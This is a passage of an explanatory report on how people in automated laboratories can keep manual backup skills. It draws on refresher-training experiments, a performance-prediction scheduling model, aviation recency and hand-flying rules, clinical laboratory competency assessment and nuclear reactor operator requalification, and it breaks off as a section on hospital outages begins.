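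Across the three experiments, students who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice reduced mistakes more than the skill test did. The skill test and mental rehearsal did not differ on mistakes. Results for output were less consistent. In the temperature-dependent task, students who had taken the skill test produced far more than those who had rehearsed mentally, but the refresher groups taken together did not produce significantly more than the group with no refresher.

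Frank and Kluge included the skill test because of the testing effect, in which people remember material better after being tested on it than after studying it again. Retrieving an answer takes effort, which is thought to strengthen the memory, and a test also resembles the situation in which people will need the answer. Most of the evidence involves verbal material, and the effect is less reliable for complex skills. Frank and Kluge did not reproduce it, but their comparison favoured practice because the practice group did four start-ups and the test group did only one. A fairer experiment would give both groups four attempts and withhold the manual from one group.

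None of the groups simply reread the manual, although having staff reread a procedure and sign it is the cheapest refresher for a laboratory to arrange. Rereading would probably have worked no better than mental rehearsal. Rehearsal is more demanding, because students had to recall and reconstruct the steps, but they still made over 40 per cent of the possible mistakes. In an earlier study of four refreshers on the same simulated plant, Kluge and Frank (2014) found that a test in which people carried out the start-up preserved the skill better than a test of their knowledge of it. A written quiz on the quench is therefore a poor substitute for performing it.

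Frank and Kluge suggest that a skill test may still be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, though in these experiments the test and open-manual practice each took about 30 minutes. One start-up lasts only three or four minutes, so a laboratory could run the test in much less time than they did. The test would also show whether the person can manage unaided, which open-manual practice does not. A sensible session could start with one unaided attempt, as Oermann and colleagues' sessions did, and continue with coached practice.

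The students were beginners, and the longest gap was two weeks. They operated valves by clicking on them, so the experiments tested how well they remembered steps and timing and divided their attention, but not how well they poured, gripped or worked in gloves. An experienced chemist should forget more slowly. The refreshers may well rank the same way in a laboratory, but the size of the losses would probably differ.

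When two people have to take over together, they may also need to practise separately. Arthur and colleagues (2025) found that a short individual practice session after a period without use reduced the decay in a team's performance, but a little team practice did not reduce the decay in its members' individual skills. Whole-site exercises are therefore unlikely to replace individual practice at the bench.

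### Setting each person's next practice date

A fixed interval gives too much practice to people who forget slowly and too little to those who forget fast. Adaptive scheduling systems, as Sense, Krusmark and Jastrzembski describe them, estimate an individual's ability from regularities of memory such as learning, forgetting and spacing, and use the estimate to prescribe a personal timetable. One model behind such systems is the Predictive Performance Equation, which Walsh, Gluck and colleagues (2018) set out in *Evaluating the Theoretic Adequacy and Applied Potential of Computational Models*. It has three main steps:

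forgetting rate: d = b + m × average of [1 ÷ ln(gap + e)]

strength of the skill: M = N^c × T^(−d)

predicted performance: P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((τ − M)/s))

In the first line, the average is taken over the gaps between past sessions, and e is the constant 2.718. Longer gaps make the bracket smaller and so lower the forgetting rate, which represents the spacing effect. In the second line, N is the number of sessions so far and T is their average age, with recent sessions counting for more. Strength grows with practice and fades with time along a power curve. The third line converts strength into a performance score between 0 and 1, such as the chance of completing a quench without an error. That chance is one half when strength equals τ, and s controls how sharply it changes around that point.

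The values of b, m, τ and s are specific to each person. A computer adjusts them until the equation matches the person's past scores as closely as possible, then finds the date when predicted performance will drop to the lowest acceptable level. After the next session, it repeats the calculation with the new score, so someone who does worse than predicted gets an earlier date.

In this invented example, two chemists have each done four practice quenches, one chemist on consecutive days and the other at 30-day intervals. The same settings apply to both, with time in days: b = 0.05, m = 0.2, c = 0.1, τ = 0.5 and s = 0.1. Each session's weight in T is its age to the power −0.6.

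| | Sessions 1 day apart | Sessions 30 days apart |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting rate, d | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Predicted success 1 day after the last session | 99% | 98% |
| Predicted success 90 days after it | 40% | 86% |
| Time until predicted success falls to 80% | about 17 days | about 195 days |

A supervisor could not tell the two apart the day after their last session, but the difference is large three months later. The equation assumes a spacing effect, so the example illustrates the effect but is not evidence for it. Other settings would give very different dates.

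The equation has had some success with real people. Gluck and van Rijn worked on a study that tested and retrained people in CPR over four sessions, weeks to months apart, and the equation predicted the trainees' long-term performance. Scores on three general tests, of rhythmic tapping, memory for paired items and abstract reasoning, did not correlate with how well people first performed CPR, learned it or retained it. A chemist's own past scores on the quench should therefore be more useful for choosing a practice date than any measure of general ability.

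Showing that a personal timetable works better than a fixed one requires more than accurate prediction. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to the two timetables, then compare their later performance and how much practice they needed. Laboratories would also have trouble supplying the data for a personal timetable. Estimating its four personal settings takes at least four scores from unaided first attempts, and a chemist who practises quarterly needs nine months to produce them.

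Until a laboratory has enough scores to predict when each person will fall below the standard, it could start everyone on the same short practice interval and lengthen it only for people who keep passing their first attempt at each session. It should also schedule practice before the predicted date. If the predictions are right on average but are too early as often as they are too late, about half of the staff will already have fallen below the standard by their predicted dates.

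## Required hand-flying and recency rules in aviation

Aviation regulators set recency rules, which require pilots to have performed a task within a stated period before doing it unsupervised. The period is the same for every pilot in a given role, however quickly each one forgets. Airlines must also give their pilots simulator training and checks on a fixed schedule. However, most of what regulators publish about hand-flying on ordinary flights is advice that airlines don't have to follow.

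### What pilots must do, and how recently

US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the preceding 90 days in the type of aircraft they are about to fly. This rule, as of July 2026, is in *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. A pilot on short routes can meet it in a day or two of normal work, so it mainly affects those who seldom land, such as relief pilots on long flights. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, catching up on landings in a simulator has always been a routine chore for them.

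Other US pilots follow the eCFR's *Recent flight experience*, which has separate requirements for carrying passengers and for flying on instruments, as pilots must in cloud. *90 days recent experience* (Bobermo, 2020), a post on a pilots' forum, quotes the European rule, which closely resembles the American one. The last two rows of the table come from the eCFR's *Pilots*, which requires airlines to train pilots in hand-flying near the aircraft's limits.

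| Who | What they must have done | How recently | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airline pilots | 3 takeoffs and landings in the same type | 90 days | optional |
| Other US pilots carrying passengers | 3 takeoffs and 3 landings, alone on the controls | 90 days | optional |
| Other US pilots flying on instruments | 6 instrument approaches, plus holding patterns and course tracking | 6 months | optional |
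| European pilots flying commercially or with passengers | 3 takeoffs, approaches and landings | 90 days | optional |
| US airline pilots | hand-flown slow flight, departure and arrival; flight with unreliable airspeed readings; recovery from stalls and upsets | 24 months | compulsory |
| US airline pilots | recovery from a bounced landing | 36 months | compulsory |

Airline pilots must also take regular checks. The US rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*, requires captains to have passed a check in the past 12 months and to have completed either a check or a simulator course in the past six. In Europe, an airline's own check on normal, abnormal and emergency procedures is valid for six months, according to the British copy of the rule in the UK CAA's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*.

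The consequences of a lapse depend on the rule. A US airline pilot who misses the 90-day limit must make three takeoffs and landings observed by a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a landing from an instrument approach flown to the airline's lowest permitted limit. The check pilot then certifies the pilot as proficient or asks for more, so catching up is harder than staying current. Pilots who fall behind on instrument flying have six months to make up the missing approaches by practicing. After that, they must pass a proficiency check.

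*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that regulators used the instrument-flying experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues as guidance when they set minimum experience requirements. A US pilot can go almost two years without flying and still take off alone in clear weather, but can go only six months without practice and still fly on instruments. This difference fits the evidence that people forget procedures before they lose control skills. The 90-day limit for carrying passengers fits less well, because landing depends heavily on physical skill. Regulators seem to have considered the consequences of a mistake as well as how fast the skill fades.

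The 90-day period is a workable convention, and measurements of skill decay show nothing special about day 90. When the pandemic grounded most aircraft, EASA (2020), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told national authorities how they could relax the rule. They could require fewer landings or lengthen the period, provided the exemption lasted no more than eight months and the airline assessed the risk. A laboratory that adopted the 90-day figure would still need to test whether it suited its own tasks.

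### The crash behind the simulator training

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot when its speed fell too low. A stall warning shook the control column and the autopilot disconnected, so the captain had to fly by hand. The correct response was to lower the nose and add power, but the captain pulled back on the column. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

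The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, gave the captain's inappropriate response to the warning as the probable cause. The crew had also failed to notice the falling speed. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that the NTSB concluded pilots needed specific training in active monitoring, which the airline's course on crew teamwork had not covered.

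The crash was one of the reasons for a new training rule, according to PBS's *Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp*. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published the rule as *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013). The rule added the compulsory simulator exercises in the table, including recovery from a full stall. The compliance date was 12 March 2019, ten years and a month after the crash (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

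The captain's mistake is weak evidence of skill decay. Before the new rule, airlines did not have to give pilots practice in recovering from a full stall, so a pilot could first face one in an emergency. The accident better illustrates Bainbridge's point about the rare, hard tasks that automation leaves to people.

In a second accident, in July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway at San Francisco. The NTSB determined that the crew had not properly understood the automated systems, had let the speed drop through poor monitoring and had failed to abandon the landing properly. More hand-flying practice might have helped, but it does not teach a pilot what an autopilot mode will do next. Similarly, a chemist can be excellent at manual additions and still not know which devices keep running after the robot stops.

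Two years is also a long time between practice sessions for an emergency. Even yearly practice was too little for most nurses in the resuscitation trial by Anderson and colleagues. Pilots get far more related practice between sessions than those nurses did, since they fly the aircraft and take other checks, but ordinary flying gives them no practice in recovering from a stall.

### Advice to fly by hand

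The recency rule requires a few landings, but it sets no minimum amount of hand-flying during the rest of a flight. The FAA encourages that hand-flying without requiring it. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page safety alert, reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots hand-fly when workload was low, and warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover the aircraft quickly from trouble.

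The FAA alert *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) urged airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals occasionally, with different combinations of aids switched off. The captain would decide on each flight whether conditions were suitable. The alert also advised airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for them.

The FAA's landing rule is also a quota, but a fairly harmless one, because every flight ends in a landing anyway. A quota of hand-flown hours could tempt a pilot who was behind at the end of the month to switch off the autopilot in bad weather. Similarly, if a laboratory required one manual run per quarter and left staff to find the time, they could be tempted to leave the run until the last afternoon of the quarter and use whichever batch was in progress.

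The FAA put most of this advice into a longer document, the circular *Flightpath Management* (2022), which states that it does not have the force of law. The circular also recommends starting a check of hand-flying during the descent, when the pilot also has to plan the approach, manage the aircraft's speed and height, and deal with changes from air traffic control. A check that covers only the last few miles of the approach, with the aircraft already lined up and its flaps and wheels down, tests little besides steering. By the same reasoning, a check on the emergency quench should begin when the alarm sounds, because starting with the right bottle already open on the bench skips the part that people forget first.

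The circular also recommends that pilots practise taking control from the automation and from each other, both when they expect to and when they don't. In some accidents, both pilots were flying and neither was monitoring. The recommended handover therefore has three steps: one pilot gives up the controls aloud, the other accepts them aloud, and the first confirms the handover and checks it visually. A similar problem could easily occur in a laboratory if two chemists rush to the same vessel and both reach for the valve while nobody reads the temperature.

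The circular was still current in 2026, and that May AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, recommended it to anyone flying turbine aircraft. European advice is more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revision of a 2013 bulletin, encourages hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It notes that the FAA suggests extensive manual flight in normal operations, and asks for careful assessment of the conditions under which pilots should practise with passengers on board. The bulletin is not mandatory either, because EASA judged the problem did not warrant a binding safety directive.

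### Whether the airlines followed the advice

Three years after the first alert, the FAA did not know whether that alert had made any difference. The DOT Office of Inspector General sent auditors to nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation for 90 per cent of flying time but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

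Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying under normal conditions. One told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments, which sounds like the FAA's own advice. But its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the policy gave them almost no chance to practice in flight.

Training had similar gaps. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly manually, and only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. One pilot who carried out evaluations for the FAA said that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during tests, to reduce the chance of a mistake. Examiners therefore learned little about those pilots' manual skill.

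The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots got enough manual practice. The FAA agreed but said its 2013 training rule already covered this. The auditors kept the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough.

The audit took place before airlines had to comply with that rule, so it cannot show the rule's eventual effect. It gives a good picture of what happened to the voluntary part of the scheme, although nine airlines are too few to estimate how common each problem was. A before-and-after comparison would have needed records of hand-flying from before the alert, and most of the nine airlines were not analysing autopilot use even three years after it. The pandemic would also complicate any comparison around the 2019 compliance date, because it cut pilots' flying within a year of that date.

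Researchers could also test the advice by comparing pilots from different airlines in the same simulator. EASA reports that some European operators require full automation at all times except takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Researchers would have to allow for differences in routes and recruitment. Testing the same pilots before and after an airline changed its policy would be better still. For now, the closest evidence is the link between recent practice and precision in *Flying the Needles*, which supports practice in general but not any particular rule.

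### Hand-flying with a computer's guidance

Hand-flying with the flight director on should preserve less of a pilot's skill than hand-flying with it off. With it on, the pilot only has to match a symbol on a display, instead of having to read speed, height and course from separate instruments and work out the correction. Matching the symbol exercises the hands but leaves out much of the mental work, and the mental skills fade faster.

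This is an inference from what each kind of practice involves, and the usual evidence for it is indirect. A 2010 study described by the DOT Office of Inspector General tested 30 experienced US airline pilots on basic instruments. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, average scores ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs to 2.4 for holding patterns, which require a pilot to keep track of position and timing. Yet 80 per cent of these pilots said they usually hand-flew below 10,000 feet. If they did most of that with a flight director, it would explain how they could practise often and still do badly without one. They may also have overestimated how much they practised. And because nobody had tested them earlier, they may never have been good at flying on basic instruments.

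The 16 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, according to Werfelman. They reported moderate recent practice without the autopilot and very little with the flight director off as well. The study cannot show which kind of practice preserves more skill, because it compared the pilots' performance with and without the flight director on one day. Even that comparison is hard to use, because Werfelman writes that the pilots missed more speed targets with the flight director on when they abandoned a landing, but the accompanying table lists the worse figure for basic instruments.

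An experiment could settle the matter by having some pilots practise with the flight director and others without it for several months, then testing everyone without it. Until someone runs one, laboratories have good reason to vary the help staff get during practice, but they don't know how much difference it makes. A chemist who adds reagent by hand whenever a screen displays "add next portion" is getting the same kind of help as a pilot following a flight director. If the screen might fail along with the robot, some practice sessions should take place with it switched off.

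### Practising with passengers on board

Hand-flying takes up much of one pilot's attention, so the other has more to monitor and may also have to handle the radio and change settings. A mistake by either pilot could endanger passengers, who did not ask to be on a training flight. An airline can reasonably object that hand-flying practice adds a small risk to many flights to reduce the risk in a rare emergency, and that the size of neither effect is known.

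Regulators limit when pilots practise hand-flying. The FAA lists conditions for the captain to weigh, including weather, traffic, time of day, fatigue and the crew's experience. In some airspace, pilots must use the autopilot for precision. EASA asks airlines to monitor recorded flight data for the number and size of deviations from normal precision, and to adjust their policies if the drawbacks of this practice outweigh the benefits.

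Limiting practice to quiet conditions makes it safer but also less like an emergency. A pilot who hand-flies only on clear mornings with little traffic keeps some feel for the aircraft, but gets no practice at flying by hand while diagnosing a fault and talking to air traffic control. At the airline whose pilots never met "low-threat" conditions, the limits left them with almost no hand-flying practice of any kind.

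Simulators fill much of the gap because pilots can practise dangerous failures in them safely, but the exercises tend to be predictable. The audit cites a 2013 NASA study which found that pilots' responses to abnormal events practised in training might not carry over well to less predictable situations. The FAA accepts this point and recommends unexpected scenarios alongside the familiar exercises. It also wants pilots to continue a failure exercise through to the landing, instead of stopping after the first few memorised actions.

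Pilots need both simulator sessions and hand-flying on ordinary flights. Simulator sessions cover emergencies but come months apart, while ordinary flights offer frequent practice at the easier parts. Laboratories have a similar choice between rehearsals and live batches, but they have no passengers to put at risk, so they can set aside a cheap batch for practice. If the reaction itself can hurt someone, the first attempts should use harmless materials.

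### What a laboratory would have to replace

Aviation's rules depend on institutions that took decades to build. Every pilot holds a personal licence, so an authority can attach conditions to each pilot individually. Pilots log their landings and instrument approaches, so an airline can check whether they are within the recency limit. The FAA approves simulators at different levels and specifies which level each exercise requires. The regulator can also forbid an airline to use a pilot whose recency has lapsed, even when the airline is short of crew.

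An automated research laboratory usually has no equivalent of the licence. It may keep training records, but these are seldom used to stop anyone from stepping in when a robot fails, and no outside authority sets a recency period for manual additions. The manager who would enforce such a rule is often the person who loses output when staff are away practising. The audit suggests that laboratories would be inconsistent about voluntary practice, since even airlines under a powerful regulator were inconsistent about practice that was only recommended.

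Logging is the easiest part to copy. Automated equipment typically records its actions in detail, while manual work may leave only a note that the run finished. A useful entry would record the person, the task, the date, and whether the person had a checklist, a prompt or a colleague's help. Hours spent supervising the line would not count, for the same reason that 623 hours in the cockpit did not keep the 16 pilots good at navigating by radio beacon.

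Approved simulators are much harder for laboratories to copy. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so many airlines can share the cost of an accurate simulator and agree on what a good landing looks like. A laboratory's synthesis line may be unique, and its chemistry may change next month. Staff can rehearse on the real glassware with water, but water does not heat up when they add the reagent, so they get practice at the sequence and the handling but very little at controlling the temperature.

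An airline checks a pilot's recency before the flight and can find a replacement or cancel, but a laboratory robot may fail at any hour, leaving the task to whoever is on duty. Recency would therefore have to be a condition for starting a hazardous run, with at least one person who has practiced recently enough either present or close enough to arrive in time. If the rule only barred out-of-practice staff from taking over, there could be nobody permitted to handle a vessel that is warming up.

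## Periodic competency assessment in laboratories and nuclear control rooms

A competency assessment is a scheduled check that a particular person can still do a particular task. A recency rule covers only how recently someone did the task, not how well they did it. US law requires competency assessments in most clinical laboratories, which test patient samples, and requires nuclear reactor operators to pass regular examinations.

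The clinical rules implement the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). A federal health agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), administers them. The rules apply to laboratories that report results for individual patients, so an automated chemistry or materials laboratory would be adopting them voluntarily.

### Six checks on each person

CLIA exempts the simplest tests, which it calls "waived", from competency assessment. For the rest, the assessor must do six things, which the eCFR's *Enrollment and testing of samples* sets out:

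1. Watch the person test patients' samples in the course of routine work.
2. Monitor how the person records and reports results.
3. Review worksheets, quality control records, proficiency testing results and maintenance records.
4. Watch the person maintain the instruments and check that they work.
5. Have the person test samples that the laboratory has already analysed, blind samples, or samples from an outside testing programme.
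6. Assess the person's problem-solving.

Direct observation can reveal working habits that don't appear in records. Iowa's State Hygienic Laboratory warns in its guidance that staff may gradually invent shortcuts or skip steps to save time, and that nobody will notice unless someone watches them work.

The laboratory assesses each person at least twice in their first year of testing patients' samples and at least once a year after that. If it changes a method or instrument, it must reassess people on the new one before they report results from it. When a new analyser replaces a manual method, the laboratory therefore checks how well staff run the analyser at the same time as they stop practising the manual method.

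In laboratories that perform the most complex tests, a technical supervisor with specified qualifications does the assessments. CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), a guide for inspectors, allows the supervisor to delegate them to another qualified person, preferably in writing, but the supervisor remains responsible. If the director does all the testing, CMS's *Assessing Personnel Competency* suggests using proficiency samples or having another organisation review the director's work. A research laboratory with only one chemist who can still do a manual addition would need a similar arrangement.

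Under CLIA, the laboratory largely decides what happens to someone who does badly in these assessments, because CLIA sets no general pass mark and no fixed penalty for failing. However, the director must have a policy for identifying who needs remedial training and ensure that people have shown they can do the work reliably before they test patients' samples.

### Proficiency testing checks the laboratory

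In proficiency testing, an outside organisation sends a laboratory samples for which the organisation knows the correct results, then scores the results the laboratory reports. A bacteriology programme, for example, must send at least five samples each time, at least three times a year. Most specialties require a score of 80 per cent, but ABO blood typing requires 100. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, may have to retrain its staff and can eventually lose its certificate for that kind of testing.

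The staff who normally do the test must handle the scheme's samples alongside patients' samples and test them no more often than usual. They may not discuss the results with other laboratories before the deadline. The tester signs a statement that these conditions were met, so they know which samples are the scheme's and can take extra care with them.

In an invented example, ten technicians share a bacteriology test, and a different one handles each of the year's three rounds, leaving seven untested that year. The scheme can also easily miss a weak technician among the three who are tested. Someone who gets three samples in ten wrong has a 53 per cent chance of passing a round, which requires getting at least four of five samples right. If that person handled all three rounds, the laboratory would have a better than even chance of failing no more than one.

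CLIA closes some of this gap by requiring laboratories to rotate routine quality control samples among everyone who performs a test. But operators usually know the range a control sample's result should fall in, so it tests them less than an unknown sample would.

Pap smears are an exception because the scheme tests every person who reads them. Each reader examines ten slides a year and must score at least 90 per cent. Someone who fails takes another ten-slide test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must provide remedial training and have someone else re-examine every slide the person reads until that person passes a 20-slide test. After a third, the person must stop reading slides until they have completed at least 35 hours of further education and passed another 20-slide test. A research laboratory could adopt the same sequence for a hazardous manual task, retesting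 people quickly after a first failure, supervising them after a second and suspending them from the task after a third.

### Whether a manual backup needs its own assessment

CLIA's rules on competency assessment do not mention backup methods. CLIA does require a laboratory's procedure manual to describe what staff should do if a test system stops working, but the plan could be to send the samples elsewhere. If the plan is for staff to perform the test by hand, the laboratory's duty to keep them competent implicitly covers manual testing. CMS's guidance makes this a little clearer by applying the six checks to "every test performed".

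The College of American Pathologists (CAP) requires the laboratories it accredits to assess staff on "both primary and back-up methods used for patient testing" (*2025 CAP Top 10 Most Common Checklist Deficiencies*, 2026). A test system can be manual or automated, and two systems for the same test need separate assessments. A technician who passes on the analyser must therefore also pass on the manual method. However, the phrase "used for patient testing" may not cover a written method that nobody has used for years.

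ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, is less specific. Its 2022 edition requires laboratories to define the competence each role needs and decide how often to assess it. It has no separate rule for manual backups, so these fall under the general requirement that staff be competent in the work they are responsible for. The standard also calls for laboratories to rehearse their plans for disruption where practicable.

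CLIA requires proficiency testing only for the primary method, so the testing won't show whether staff can still perform the backup method. The College requires laboratories to compare their primary and backup methods at least twice a year. These comparisons show whether the two methods agree, but the laboratory could have its best manual technician do all of them.

Even when a laboratory must assess staff on the manual backup method, several of the six checks provide little evidence. They rely on worksheets, maintenance records and reported results from routine work, in which nobody uses the manual method, so the assessor has to arrange a demonstration. The Joint Commission, an accreditor, accepts skills demonstrations when observing real tests is especially difficult, such as during surgery, according to its *Non-waived Testing*. A demonstration is probably also the most practical way to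 assess backup skills in a research laboratory, although the exception is not aimed at backup methods.

### How reactor operators keep their licences

A US reactor operator has a personal licence that covers one facility and lasts six years. To keep it active, the operator must work a minimum number of shifts, follow a continuous training programme and pass examinations. The table lists the main requirements as of August 2026, taken from the eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*.

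| Requirement | Power reactor | Non-power reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed each calendar quarter | seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts | 4 hours |
| Supervised work after falling short | 40 hours, with a full plant tour and shift handovers | 6 hours |
| Length of each training cycle | 24 months at most | similar, with approved changes |
| Examinations | written examination and annual operating test | written examination and annual operating test |

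Non-power reactors include the small ones that universities use for research. Their lighter requirements show that a regulator can scale such a scheme to the size of the facility, but they are not evidence that four hours a quarter is enough to preserve skill. Newer licensing rules, in Part 53 of the eCFR, keep the 24-month limit and require each plant to train operators in the safety functions specific to its design.

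If an operator does not meet the training and examination requirements, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can require further training and proof of its completion before the operator returns to licensed duties. Training programmes must also offer an accelerated course to anyone whose evaluation clearly shows a need for it. Under CLIA, no outside authority has comparable control over individual technicians, except those who read Pap smears.

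The quarterly shifts keep operators familiar with the plant and its current condition. But like a pilot's required landings, they may give no practice at handling an emergency, because the plant can run at steady power all quarter. Operators have to get that practice in training.

### Failed automation in the simulator

The regulation lists 27 exercises for the training programme. Operators must perform 12 of them every year, including shutting down the plant, controlling its feedwater by hand and responding to a loss of coolant. They must perform the rest every two years, including most of the failures of automatic equipment, such as a fault in a control system that affects the nuclear reaction, a failed nuclear instrument or control rods that will not move. A plant does not have to follow this list if the Commission approves a programme that the plant has built from an analysis of the job.

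In an invented scenario of this kind, a sensor fails and the automatic system starts withdrawing control rods, which raises the reactor's power. The examiner watches whether the operators notice the movement, compare the sensor with others, switch the rods to manual control and stabilise the plant. The examiner can then add a second fault that prevents the reactor from shutting down automatically when it should, so the operators have to shut it down themselves.

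The first fault tests whether operators recognise that the automation is doing the wrong thing, and the second tests whether they notice that it has done nothing. Together they test the whole response, from noticing a problem to acting in time. A laboratory could design a similar drill by first stopping the coolant circulator and then disabling the alarm that should have reported it.

The rules also allow operators to simulate an emergency at the plant's real control panel by discussing what they would do without touching the controls. But once a plant comes under the later simulator provisions, it must use an approved simulator for this part of the evaluation. A discussion can show whether operators understand the fault, but not how long they would take to find the right switch.

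The Commission takes its examination criteria for initial licences from a standard called NUREG-1021, according to the eCFR's *§ 55.40 Implementation*. Requalification examinations sample many of the same topics. No annual test could cover every possible failure, so an operator can pass without having faced the one that eventually happens.

In the training exercises, senior operators also receive credit for directing others without touching the controls. This suits them because they normally direct the response, but it would be wrong for a laboratory supervisor who may be alone with a warming vessel at night.

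### What each check can miss

| Check | What it observes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CLIA competency assessment | each person's routine work, records and problem-solving | rare failures and rusty backup skills |
| Proficiency testing | the laboratory's results by its primary method | weak individuals and all backup methods |
| Reactor written examination | what an operator knows | speed and handling of the controls |
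| Reactor operating test | what an operator does in selected situations | situations outside the sample |
| Quarterly shift requirement | time worked | quality of work and readiness for emergencies |

CLIA's assessment works best for everyday tasks, because the assessor can draw on a year of ordinary results, while reactor simulators work better for rare ones. Staff in an automated laboratory rarely have to take over by hand, so a laboratory that relied on reviewing records would learn a lot about how they supervise robots but almost nothing about how they would do the robots' work themselves.

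These examinations and assessments can also give a misleading result if staff prepare specially for them. In the earlier scheduling example, a chemist who practised a quench on four consecutive days fell below an 80 per cent success rate after about 17 days. If the assessment took place the day after the last session and the pass was valid for a year, the chemist would spend most of that year below the standard.

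Those figures come from an invented case. Preparing for the test is useful, since any practice is better than none, but the laboratory would be wrong to treat the score as a measure of readiness on an ordinary day. CLIA's Pap smear tests may be announced or unannounced, but laboratories receive at least 30 days' notice of the announced ones, which gives staff plenty of time to study.

Blind samples avoid this problem in routine testing, because technicians do not know which samples to prepare for. They cannot work for a manual backup, because a technician suddenly asked to do the analyser's work by hand will realise it is a test. A laboratory could instead choose the assessment date at random and give an hour's notice, which is enough time to arrange cover and safe materials but not to rehearse several times. To include the handover from a failed robot, the assessor would have to give no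 notice.

### Why a quiz cannot certify manual skill

A test is valid for a purpose if its results support the conclusion people draw from them. A written quiz on a quench is valid for checking whether a chemist remembers the steps, but not for certifying that the chemist can carry them out. In the trial that compared weekly resuscitation sessions with a two-day course, the weekly group did better in two practical skills, but the written scores did not show this advantage.

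Failing a quiz also does not prove that someone has lost a skill, because some people perform a task well but describe it badly. Many fluent typists would struggle to write out a keyboard's layout from memory. Similarly, a chemist who cannot answer a written question may still reach for the right valve at the vessel.

Suppose a laboratory has 40 technicians, of whom 30 can perform a quench and 10 cannot. If 27 of the capable technicians and 7 of the others pass a quiz, then 7 of the 34 who pass, or 21 per cent, cannot do the task. Without the quiz, a laboratory that assumed everyone was capable would have been wrong about 25 per cent of its staff. The quiz has barely reduced that risk, and it has failed three people who can do the task.

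A written test is still useful alongside a practical one. It can cover many faults in an hour, including some too dangerous to stage, and can reveal that someone has misunderstood why a step matters. Reactor operators have to pass both types of test.

A practical test needs several attempts to be reliable. A chemist who completes the quench correctly 70 per cent of the time has only a 34 per cent chance of passing three attempts in a row. It is better to spread the attempts over several months, because relearning would inflate the results if all three took place on the same afternoon.

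### Evidence on later performance

Most of what the College of American Pathologists (CAP) publishes about competency assessment is data on whether laboratories followed the rules. The requirement to assess all six elements appears in its 2025 list of the ten most common deficiencies and in its *2022 CAP Top 10 Most Common Checklist Deficiencies*. Inspectors often cited laboratories for failing to document every element or for treating all manual tests as a single system. In 2022, a common fault was failing to assess new staff twice in their first year.

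These lists show that laboratories find the requirement difficult to meet, particularly for manual methods. They do not compare later error rates between laboratories that complied and those that did not, and a laboratory's paperwork may not reflect how skilled its staff are.

The reactor rules are also hard to evaluate from examination results alone. Every licensed operator has to requalify, so there is no comparison group of similar operators who aren't examined. A high pass rate could mean that the training works, that the examinations are easy or that operators prepare well for a date they know in advance.

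Frank and Kluge's experiments with a simulated plant offer some indirect support, because students who had taken an unaided skill test later made fewer mistakes than those who had no refresher. An assessment that involves doing the task is therefore also practice. But those students were beginners, and yearly practice was too little for most nurses in the resuscitation trial. An annual assessment is more likely to help by identifying people who need further practice, provided the laboratory then gives it to them.

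Researchers could measure the benefit of periodic assessment directly by randomly assigning staff to annual, more frequent or no assessment, retraining anyone who did badly, and later giving everyone the same unannounced test with harmless materials. A regulated laboratory could not leave some of its staff unassessed, but most automated research laboratories could run this trial because no law requires them to assess manual skills.

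## Drills for working without automation, and what real outages showed

A laboratory can have a competent person for every manual task and still be unable to work by hand. Competency assessments test one person on one task, usually with the right supplies at hand and a properly labelled sample. In a whole-site drill, the laboratory runs for a set time without some or all of its automation, so staff also have to do the work that connects the tasks.

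Short individual refreshers leave out several tasks that staff must do when automation fails. Suppose robots normally carry vials between a synthesis line, a purification station and an analyser, while software tracks each vial. If the software fails, somebody has to label every vial by hand in solvent-resistant ink. Chemists going home have to tell the next shift which vessels are still reacting. Staff need paper forms, hand pipettes and the right tips, which the storeroom may have stopped stocking when the robots arrived. Somebody also has to decide when to stop waiting for the software and start working by hand, and later when it is safe to switch back.

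A drill also shows how many samples staff can process by hand. In a hypothetical laboratory, the robots process 400 samples a day and the staff can process 120 by hand, so a five-day outage leaves a backlog of 1,400. If the restored robots can process 500 a day while 400 new samples keep arriving, clearing the backlog takes another 14 days. A laboratory that knows these figures in advance can decide on the first morning of an outage which samples to refuse.

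### Three hospital laboratory outages

Hospital laboratories have had to work by hand for weeks after cyberattacks. These attacks show what happens when a whole laboratory loses its usual way of working, though they are an imperfect guide to a failed synthesis line because they disabled information systems more than robots.

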